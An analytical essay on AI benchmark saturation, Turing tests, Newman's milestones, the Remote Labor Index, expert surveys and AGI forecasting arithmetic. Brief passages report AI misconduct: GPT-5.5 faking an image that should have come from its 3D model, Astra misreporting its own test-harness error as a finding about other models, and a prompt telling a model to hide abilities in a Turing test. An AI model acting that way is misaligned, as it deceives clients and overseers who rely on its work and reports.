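ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, are sets of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. Humanity's Last Exam is a large collection of difficult questions written by specialists in many subjects. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems.

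| Benchmark and launch date | Early score | Recent score | Time from launch to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) | About six years |
| Humanity's Last Exam (January 2025) | Under 10% | 57.2% with tools (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Not reached in 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Under 5% | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) | Not reached in 11 months |
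| FrontierMath Tier 4 (July 2025) | About 5% | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 months |

Two of the four meet the rule. ARC-AGI-2 was close in February 2026, and the stronger models released since then have probably raised the score. Whether ARC-AGI-3 would be a third pass or a third failure depends on whether the score that counts is Astra's 99.9% or its 62.7% on the Standard harness.

The time a benchmark takes to saturate can hide how unevenly scores rose. Language models scored 5% or less on ARC-AGI-1 until 2024, and then OpenAI's o3 reached about 76% in December of that year. Dividing 95 points by the six years to saturation would wrongly suggest steady progress, because scores stayed low for most of that time.

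The early and recent scores also come from somewhat different tests. Astra was allowed to use tools for the Humanity's Last Exam score that AGI Society gives, but the first models tested had none. Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of its problems, and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. If the same share of the original Tier 4 was faulty, a model that solved two or three of the 50 problems had solved up to 10% of the sound ones. The corrections therefore explain only a few percentage points of the rise. OpenAI rounds its score to 98% and calls Tier 4 saturated, and Epoch AI agreed, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

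### Chess, Go and the Turing test

The older contests are easier to grade. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in 2016. Both were specialized programs, so their wins count as milestones passed but don't show that any general system could play that well.

It is harder to judge whether the Turing test has been passed, because it has several pass marks. Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. A stricter standard requires judges to mistake the machine for a person as often as they recognize a real person.

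Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public online Turing test in which GPT-4, with the best of several prompts, passed 49.7% of its games, compared with 66% for human participants. Judges were therefore right about GPT-4 only half the time, which is well within Turing's limit. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turns a user's remarks into questions, passed 22% of its games, slightly more than GPT-3.5 did. The judges relied mainly on linguistic style and on social and emotional traits, so the test measured manner at least as much as intelligence.

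*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) used the prompt that had done best in earlier games. The prompt told the model not to be too knowledgeable, especially about languages and mathematics, and the software delayed the model's messages. Answering every question instantly and correctly would have revealed that the model was a machine, so it had to hide some of its abilities to pass.

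*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), by the same researchers, used the three-party format. Each participant spent five minutes in simultaneous conversations with a person and a machine, then decided which was the person. The researchers tested four systems in two randomized, controlled experiments on separate populations, and registered their plans in advance. Random guessing would give each machine a 50% win rate.

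| System | Share of games in which judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same prompt | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three times out of four. They chose LLaMa 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance, so they couldn't reliably tell it from a person. GPT-4o, included as a baseline, did no better than ELIZA.

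GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test on Turing's terms and on the stricter ones. Testing two populations guards against a fluke in one of them, but longer conversations run by an independent group would be better evidence. The 2023 participants who knew more about language models, or who had played more games, were better at spotting the machine, so practiced judges given an hour might get a different result.

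### Newman's list after three years

Newman's milestones, which Second Thoughts published in 2023, are a useful check on the scores above because he wrote them before the results were known and tried to describe real work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, so AI has very probably passed his mathematics competition milestone. The nine main milestones have a more mixed record.

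| Milestone | Grade in late 2026 | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve open-source software issues | Partly passed | High success on selected tasks, but no target percentage |
| Do freelance jobs from online marketplaces | Partly passed | The best system completes 41% of a fixed sample |
| Make business decisions while talking to customers | Undecidable | Outsiders can't see how closely companies supervise the AI |
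| Act as an executive assistant | Undecidable | "Significant numbers" of users has no figure |
| Complete a software project of *x* hours | Passed for a day's work, open for a month's | Newman left *x* blank |
| Create new theorems, discoveries or designs | Partly passed | Many proofs, but few have been through a competitive journal |
| Write a good novel | Undecidable | No agreed judge or standard |
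| Do laundry in an unfamiliar house | Open | Robots work mostly in limited settings |
| Displace workers in job *x* | Passed for some freelance writing | Newman left *x* blank |

Progress has been greatest on the software milestones. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested models on 21 tasks involving Ruby on Rails, a widely used framework for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 of the tasks at least once, at a total cost of $75. But Kryukov and Petrov selected those tasks, whereas Newman asked what percentage of the issues on a project's public list an AI could resolve, including work that would take experts years.

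Newman gave one hour, eight hours and one month as example lengths for longer projects. METR's results suggest that AI can complete projects of the first two lengths, at least at a 50% success rate. The evidence for a month is mostly anecdotal. According to Anthropic, one of its engineers asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, and more than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed the code over eight days, producing a system that starts up and runs (TechRadar, *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*). A person working alone would need far more than a month to do this. But the company chose the example, and a single success doesn't show how often such projects fail.

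Newman counted new theorems only if the results were important enough for a genuinely competitive journal or a commercial product, and if several appeared across different fields. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to AGI Society, an unreleased model produced the proof and Astra then helped to formalize and verify it, but the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

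A Lean proof removes most doubt about the reasoning, but mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and judge whether the theorem matters. Journals can take a year or more to do this, so there will be a delay between proving a theorem and meeting Newman's condition. Discoveries and designs are harder to grade. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed several devices from scratch, including a speakerphone and a handheld virtual pet. A device would meet Newman's terms only if a company went on to sell it.

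The milestones for customer decisions and executive assistance depend on trust. In 2023 a customer could sometimes persuade a language model to grant a refund by claiming to have cast a spell on it. Newman therefore reasoned that businesses would give an AI real authority only once it could resist such tricks. He would count a pass only if the AI had no more oversight than a human employee. Outsiders rarely know how many refunds a manager reviews, or how much freedom people give an assistant that reads their email. A laboratory test of resistance to manipulation would help, but it would be a proxy for the trust Newman wanted to observe.

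The milestone of writing a novel has no judge. Newman ruled out human editing, and also sales as evidence, since a book by an AI could sell as a curiosity. A fair test would have experienced editors read complete novels without knowing who wrote them, which takes each editor many hours. Short stories would take much less time to judge but wouldn't show whether a system can keep characters and plot consistent over several hundred pages.

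### Freelance work and the Remote Labor Index

The freelance milestone has the best data. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on real projects that clients had paid professionals to do. The 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and include architectural plans, animated advertisements, sound editing and data analysis (Scale AI, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 2025). The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI system gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

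The index uses a fixed set of 240 projects, so it avoids the problem that worried Newman, in which AI takes over the easy jobs and leaves only hard ones to test it on. The best system completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and 15.8% by July 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on 10 November 2026, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%. Chance alone could move the top score by about six points either way, which is too little to explain Fable's 20-point lead.

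Some of the progress since 2025 came from better test conditions. At launch, each system could spend up to $30 per project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, by July systems had up to 24 hours, a graphics processor when they needed one, and a second AI agent that criticized the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. These conditions are reasonable because a client would care only about the finished product, but the rise from 2.5% reflects changes in models, software and spending together.

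The Center for AI Safety, which built the index with Scale AI, says the top score doubles every three months. The figures so far fit this, but the trend can't continue for long, since a score of 41.3% growing at that rate would reach 100% in less than four months.

The index also leaves out a lot of remote work. Scale AI lists 23 of Upwork's 64 categories as covered, and excludes jobs that involve talking to clients, physical labor or results that take a long time to assess, such as improving a website's position in search results. Systems do best at audio, images, reports and finding data. They have more trouble when many files must be consistent, such as different views of the same house in 3D.

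The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons from the results, but the method didn't work because models were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken professionals longer. Models can't transcribe music, even when a professional could do it quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's pattern, in which success falls as tasks get longer, holds for software but apparently not for this wider mix of work.

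### Displaced workers

The evidence of displacement is strongest at the cheap end of the same market. A study of nearly two million job postings found that demand for freelance writing fell by about 30% within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, according to IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026). Those eight months ended in the summer of 2023, so AI was already displacing some writers in the year Newman wrote his list.

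Later figures suggest that the mix of work is changing as he expected. The marketplace Fiverr's active buyers fell from 3.3 million in September 2025 to 2.4 million a year later, while the average buyer's spending rose by 12.9% to $373. Together, these figures imply that total spending fell by about 18%. Upwork's chief executive told investors that AI had reduced activity on contracts of $500 or less, a range that includes the median project in the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, also finds that demand is shifting, with larger budgets for AI-related projects.

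Newman allowed any job to fill the blank, so one clear case is enough for a pass. A pass doesn't mean that AI is displacing workers in general. *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (Potts, 2026) describes a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which found that the use of AI at work did not match the industry's claims.

### Laundry and household robots

Besides laundry, Newman would accept cleaning up or cooking a meal in the unfamiliar houses. The houses must also be new to the robot's developers, but the robot may talk briefly with each owner about where things are.

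Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that existing robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, but mostly in limited settings. Newman chose an unfamiliar house to exclude such settings, so the estimate does not show that robots have passed Newman's milestone. Warehouses suit robots because a company can arrange the building around them. Robots can do little of a nurse's or general repairer's work, even under highly controlled conditions.

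Progress in robotics has been slow. Anthropic finds that the share of physical work still beyond robots has shrunk by only about 2% a year. At that rate, it would take about 34 years to halve what remains. Robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks, but Newman's milestone has no cost requirement, so an expensive robot could still pass.

Language models may change this rate. In April 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though not reliably. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained for, such as solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Fable 5.2 also did better than most specialized systems on RoboDojo, a simulated test with a two-armed robot. None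 of this tests Newman's milestone, because a test would have to count every failed attempt in every house.

### Why the tests in the count are unrepresentative

A model can score near the maximum on one benchmark and far below it on another. In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index. The percentages measure different things, but few people would have guessed that a model would do so much better at research mathematics than at freelance work with a median price of $200.

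One explanation is that people build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to score, such as mathematics problems with a single correct number, which a computer can mark in a moment. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it adjusted to match human decisions about earlier models. On newer models, the judge passed far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture that should have come from its 3D model. Discovering this required opening the 3D model in design software, a kind of work AI systems still do badly. Scoring a test of real work may therefore require the ability being tested.

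Suppose that general intelligence involved 100 equally important abilities, and that 40 of them were easy to measure. If AI had 36 of those 40 and only 12 of the other 60, a tally of benchmarks would show 90% when the true figure was 48%, even with no cheating and no mistakes in any individual test.

The time and money that testing takes have a similar effect. Newman pointed out that each measurement of how long people need for a one-month task takes a month of someone's time. Timing three people on each of 100 such tasks would take 25 years of work. Physical tests need robots and buildings, and someone has to put everything back between attempts. Even benchmarks designed around valuable work tend to avoid these difficulties. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three of them, including the Remote Labor Index, and concluded that their tasks were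 too self-contained for high scores to imply the automation of whole jobs.

Developers also train toward the tests. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a student to pass the SAT. They add that designers often set a benchmark's difficulty to track the newest models rather than to compare them with people. A useful new benchmark has to be hard for current systems but not out of reach, so it usually covers abilities that are about to improve. Fast saturation is therefore less surprising, and the time it takes is weak evidence about abilities that nobody has yet found worth testing.

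### Tests that nobody aimed at

A good reply to this argument is that general models also succeed on tasks nobody trained them for. If models passed benchmarks only because they had been trained for those tests, they should have remained poor at unexpected tasks.

Some of the evidence for the reply is informal. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) gave the model open-ended requests, such as to make the most impressive thing it could for his readers. He judged the resulting video about as good as a human expert's, but found important gaps that were harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier models. These requests were not a benchmark, but one enthusiastic tester choosing his own tasks can't show how often the model would fail.

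Fable 5.2's results with robots are more striking, because a language model outperformed most systems built for the purpose. But the results come from the company itself, and a model that was "never explicitly trained" for a task may still have been trained on something similar.

The Remote Labor Index is stronger evidence. Scale AI keeps 230 of the 240 projects private, so developers can't train on them. They can train on similar work, and the jump from Fable 5.1's 17.9% to Fable 5.2's 41.3% might reflect that. Even so, a model has to apply what it learned from designing one ring or editing one advertisement to a different client's ring or advertisement, which is a useful kind of generality.

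Epoch AI's own office work is a better test of how far this goes, because it consists of ordinary tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong and colleagues judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met the most requirements, at 65%, but the work on every included task would have needed revision or been rejected. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in a later round, and again none met the standard.

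Abilities carry over to work that nobody aimed at, and 65% is far more than a system that had only memorized tests could score. They carry over better to clearly specified work, such as programming and data analysis, than to work that requires judgment. Easily scored benchmarks favor clearly specified work.

Epoch AI's test is also biased in the opposite direction. Its staff removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and they now partly automate that step. If they keep removing tasks that AI can do, the score on the remaining tasks will stay low however much the models improve. Newman's self-polluting milestones have the same fault, so counting only what AI still can't do would be as misleading as counting only its famous successes.

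The claim that most once-impressive benchmarks have been solved is fairly accurate for contests and for short, self-contained problems with checkable answers, although Humanity's Last Exam is an important exception. It is not accurate for Newman's list. Only two of his nine milestones have been passed, and in both he left a detail unspecified that a generous judge can set at a day's programming or a cheap article. Three more have been partly passed, and another three can't be graded without better definitions or information that companies don't publish.

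## Turning a list of milestones into a forecast

A forecaster who has counted the milestones AI has passed still has to estimate when it will reach each of the others and decide how to combine those estimates. The largest collection of estimates for individual milestones comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016.

### Asking AI researchers

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at six leading AI research venues the year before, offering them $50. It received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the main account of the results.

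The questionnaire covered 39 tasks. Each person estimated dates for four of them, and each task received about 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced AI labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to, so a task can be feasible long before any lab does it. Some respondents gave the number of years until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the others gave the probability that it would be feasible by three fixed years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers for a task and averaged the curves. The 50% date for a task is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, which may match few respondents' own views.

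Respondents expected most of the tasks to be achieved within ten years. Those given at least a 50% chance of being achieved by 2028 included building a payment-processing website from scratch and downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help. Grace and colleagues list six tasks that respondents expected to take longer.

| Task | Years from 2023 to a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 12 |
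| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

Respondents also answered one of two questions about all human work. Some estimated when HLMI, which covers every task, would arrive. Others estimated when labor would be fully automated, meaning machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% dates mentioned earlier were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor.

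The survey told both groups to think about feasibility, not adoption, although Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring deployment as well as capability. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap between the two groups' forecasts. They note that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group had first estimated when four specific jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated, and had named a job they thought would be among the last. Naming a very hard job probably makes people think about the part of the economy that will be slowest to automate, while "every task" may only bring to mind a general impression of AI.

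Answers also differed greatly depending on whether people were asked for years or for probabilities. People who gave years put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Both groups came from the same population, so an organization that used only one format could have announced either 2040 or 2057, depending on the format. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the distribution instead of one median. With the task and occupation questions combined, researchers gave a 20% chance of full automation being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

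AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the analysis covers 1,580 respondents, and the response rate fell to 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from.

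| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | Years ahead | 50% date for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Researchers don't seem to work out their dates for HLMI from their dates for particular tasks, since the two haven't moved together. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the full-automation date moved 48 years earlier. The 50% dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

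An earlier pair of surveys shows the opposite pattern. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compares a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers with one from 2016. The date for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, but the date for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) only moved from 2058 to 2060. Among 49 people who answered in both years, the HLMI date moved from 2062 to 2076, although a change of that size could be chance in so small a group. Researchers seem to base their HLMI date on a general sense of the field rather than on their milestone forecasts.

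### Scoring the forecasts

Some of the 2016 forecasts are now old enough to check. In February 2023 a blog post from Rethink Priorities, a research organization, graded the 32 tasks using the Brier score, which is the average squared error of a set of probabilities:

B = ((p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²) / n,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

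The researchers scored 0.21. Their answers implied that about nine tasks would be feasible by then, and Rethink Priorities judged that ten were. Their score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to be feasible 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

But much of this success came from getting the total about right. A forecaster who gave each of the 32 tasks the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22. Rethink Priorities tried to test the experts' knowledge of individual tasks by randomly shuffling the forecasts among the tasks once, which gave a score of 0.31. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The experts did know something about which tasks would come first, and the grading slightly understates how much they knew, because it rounds every probability between 10% and 49% down to 10%.

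The table groups the tasks by how long the median expert in 2016 expected to wait.

| Expected wait for a 50% chance | Tasks | Feasible by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5.5 years | 8 | 4 |
| 6 to 9 years | 5 | 0 |
| 10 years | 15 | 6 |
| 20 years or more | 4 | 0 |

One way to score the experts' ordering is to pair each task that had become feasible with each one that hadn't. In the 162 pairs where the experts had given the two tasks different dates, they had put the feasible one first in 105, or 65%. Random guessing would get about half right. AI progressed faster than the experts expected at writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

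Later events have matched the predicted order less well. In 2016 the experts expected robots to fold laundry as well as people in 5.5 years and AI to win the Putnam mathematics competition in 35 years. DeepSeek's model reached a near-perfect Putnam score after nine and a half years, while household robots in late 2026 still work mostly in limited settings. The order of the 2023 list may prove even less accurate. Researchers placed solving something like a Millennium Prize problem last of its 39 tasks, and less than three years later OpenAI proposed a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem. If the proof survives scrutiny, AI will have completed that task before wiring a house.

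Experts also disagree widely about individual milestones. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 and another quarter gave it 30%.

The score of 0.21 may also make the surveys as a whole look more accurate than they are. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities post pointed out that experts in the 2022 survey had put several milestones about five years away, and ChatGPT reached them within months. That would suggest the good result for 2016 was partly luck.

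More recent forecasts about software work appear too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from spring 2026, when the best AI models had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, expected 3.5 hours. The median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Growing from 3.4 hours to eight takes one and a quarter doublings, so the experts' medians imply that each doubling would soon take more than two years.

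No such slowdown had appeared by November, when METR's results suggested that leading models had a 50% horizon of about a working week. In the spring, the best 50% horizon was about 12 hours, eight times the 80% horizon. If that ratio still holds, the 80% horizon is now about five hours, already past all three groups' forecasts for the end of 2026. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in the meantime. In a separate 2026 report on AI research, the institute itself concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

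Even a careful survey can be misread. The institute's expert panel estimated what share of its own members would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average estimate was 23%. The institute first reported this as a probability, then corrected its report after critics in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* objected that the panel had not been asked for one. An expert could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and still see no chance that a majority would.

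### When every obstacle has to fall

Suppose that ten obstacles to AGI remain, that they can be overcome in any order, and that researchers work on all of them at once. AGI then arrives when the last one is overcome. A delay in overcoming any other obstacle postpones AGI only if that obstacle becomes the last.

Suppose also that each obstacle has an 80% chance of falling by 2035. If they are independent, the chance that all ten fall by then is

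0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11,

or 11%. For an even chance of AGI by 2035, each would need a 93% chance. A forecaster can therefore be optimistic about every item on a list and still reasonably doubt that the whole list will be done in time.

At the other extreme, a single advance might remove all ten obstacles, and without it none would be removed. The chance of removing all ten is then 80%. The individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so the difference between 11% and 80% comes from how the forecaster thinks the obstacles are related.

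The truth is probably between these extremes. Suppose AI research is equally likely to go well or badly, and each obstacle has a 98% chance of being overcome by 2035 if it goes well and a 62% chance if it goes badly. Each obstacle still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all ten are overcome is now 41%. Almost all of that 41% comes from the case where research goes well. Some dependence between obstacles is likely, because computing power, money and general improvements in training affect many abilities at once.

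The same reasoning applies to waiting times. Suppose each obstacle takes five years on average, with an equal chance of falling in any month, however long it has already lasted. (Statisticians call this an exponential waiting time.) With ten independent obstacles standing, the first falls after an average of 5/10 of a year. With nine left, the next takes 5/9 of a year, and so on. The average time for all ten is

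5 × (1/10 + 1/9 + 1/8 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 14.6 years.

The last obstacle alone accounts for five of those years, although it was no harder than the others at the start. Half the list falls in the first 3.2 years and the other half takes another 11.4, even if researchers never slow down. Someone who expected the second half to take as long as the first would be wrong by about eight years.

Real obstacles differ in difficulty, and the hardest one can almost determine the date by itself. If nine independent obstacles take two years each on average and the tenth takes an average of 20, the whole list takes about 20.8 years. Better estimates for the nine easier ones would hardly change the forecast. This is why Khoja and Hiscott could concentrate on continual learning when they estimated the time to a nearly complete AGI score.

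The survey answers don't follow this arithmetic. The 50% date for HLMI was 2047, three years before the date for solving something like a Millennium Prize problem. Strictly, both dates could be right, because machines could do everything better than human workers without solving problems that have also defeated humans. But proving theorems for top journals is ordinary work for some mathematicians, and respondents gave a date of 2045 for that. If their uncertainty about such hard tasks were largely independent, HLMI should come much later than the hardest one. Either they expect machines to master the hard tasks at around the same time, or they didn't consider the tasks separately.

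### Multiplying many stages

Multiplication can also make an event look far less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination.

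Yudkowsky thinks that people who argue this way tend to forget that each probability should assume success at every earlier stage. A candidate who has passed five stages is stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be higher. People are also reluctant to call any stage nearly certain, and they overlook routes that skip a stage.

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used this kind of calculation in their 2023 essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They listed ten necessary events, such as inventing the algorithms, making the systems cheap to run and avoiding a major war. They assigned probabilities from 16% to 95%, and the product was 0.4%. They said each probability assumed the earlier events had happened, so they avoided the simplest form of the mistake. But the result still changes a lot if each probability is slightly too low. Moving all ten a third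 of the way toward certainty raises the answer from 0.4% to about 5%.

A defender of such calculations can reply that multiplying is correct when every stage is necessary and each probability takes the earlier stages into account. Refusing to multiply can be just as misleading, because people often overestimate the chance that every event in a long series will go well.

Both sides can agree on some checks. Splitting one obstacle into two shouldn't change the forecast. If an obstacle has an 80% chance of being overcome and a forecaster splits it into two equal, independent parts, each part must have an 89% chance, because 0.89 × 0.89 ≈ 0.8. Giving each part 80% would cut the total to 64% just because the list got longer. A forecaster can also group obstacles that the same advance would probably overcome. If the ten obstacles, at 80% each, form three independent groups, and everything in a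 group is overcome together, the chance of overcoming all ten is 51% instead of 11%. If the product is very different from the forecaster's direct estimate of the whole event, at least one of the two needs correcting.

### Chains of milestones

When each milestone can start only after the previous one is finished, the times add up. Ten obstacles that average five years each would take 50 years in sequence, compared with 14.6 years if the obstacles were independent and researchers worked on all of them at once.

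*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, uses a chain of four milestones. The first is a superhuman coder, an AI that does the programming work of the best engineers at an AI company, but faster and more cheaply. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which can also do the rest of AI research, including choosing what to try. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is far better than the best human at AI research. The fourth is an artificial superintelligence, which is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

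*AI 2027* dated the first stage partly by extrapolating METR's time horizons. It also used another method, which estimated when AI would saturate a benchmark of research engineering and then added time for the ways real work differs from the benchmark, such as larger codebases and less immediate feedback.

For the later stages, they estimated how long each gap would take if only people did the research, and then how much AI would speed it up. The table uses their approximate central figures. The speed-up measures overall progress in AI methods relative to what human researchers would achieve alone.

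| Gap | Human researchers only | Speed-up at start and end | Time with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 1.9 months |

The last column assumes that the speed-up grows by a constant percentage for each equal part of the work. If L is the time people would need alone, and the speed-up rises from v₁ to v₂, the gap takes

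T = L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) / ln(v₂/v₁).

The later gaps between milestones would take human researchers longer to close than the earlier ones, but they take the AI systems less time. All the gaps together would take humans 118 years of research, which the AI systems finish in about ten months. This agrees with the scenario, in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence around the end of the year.

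Nearly all of this compression depends on the speed-up continuing to rise. If it stayed at five, the same 118 years of research would take almost 24 years. The 95-year estimate matters much less, since doubling it would add only about two months. Anyone who doubts the scenario should therefore look first at how much AI can speed up research, including the parts that depend on scarce computing power or slow experiments.

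There is now some evidence about the early part of the chain. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, and OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each workday of human labor. Neither figure measures how much AI speeds up research. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instant, the project goes only twice as fast. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier is closer to the quantity in the table, but it compares two recent years, while the table compares AI-assisted research with research by people alone.

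Systems also still fail at some of the work a superhuman researcher would have to do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. It also cites tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. That date fits the recent trend for a system that succeeds half the time. A 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 would reach 500 hours, about three months of work, in early 2028 if it doubled every four months. A lab that needed more reliable results would have to wait longer.

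The *AI 2027* forecasters have changed their dates since publication. Sarma and colleagues report that in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. In their April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, compared with about seven months from 2019 to 2025. Faster doubling brings the first stage closer, but it doesn't show how long the later gaps will be, because no system has yet crossed one.

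### How the forecasting methods compare

Most forecasts of AGI don't start with a list of milestones. Sarma and colleagues reviewed the main forecasting methods in April 2026, and their figures show that the methods' forecasts, once far apart, have moved closer together.

| Method | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys (HLMI) | 2060, in 2022 | 2047, in 2023 |
| Metaculus community forecast (AGI) | About 2070, in 2020 | About 2033, in early 2026 |
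| Models based on computing power | About 2050, in 2020 | About 2030, with updated trends |

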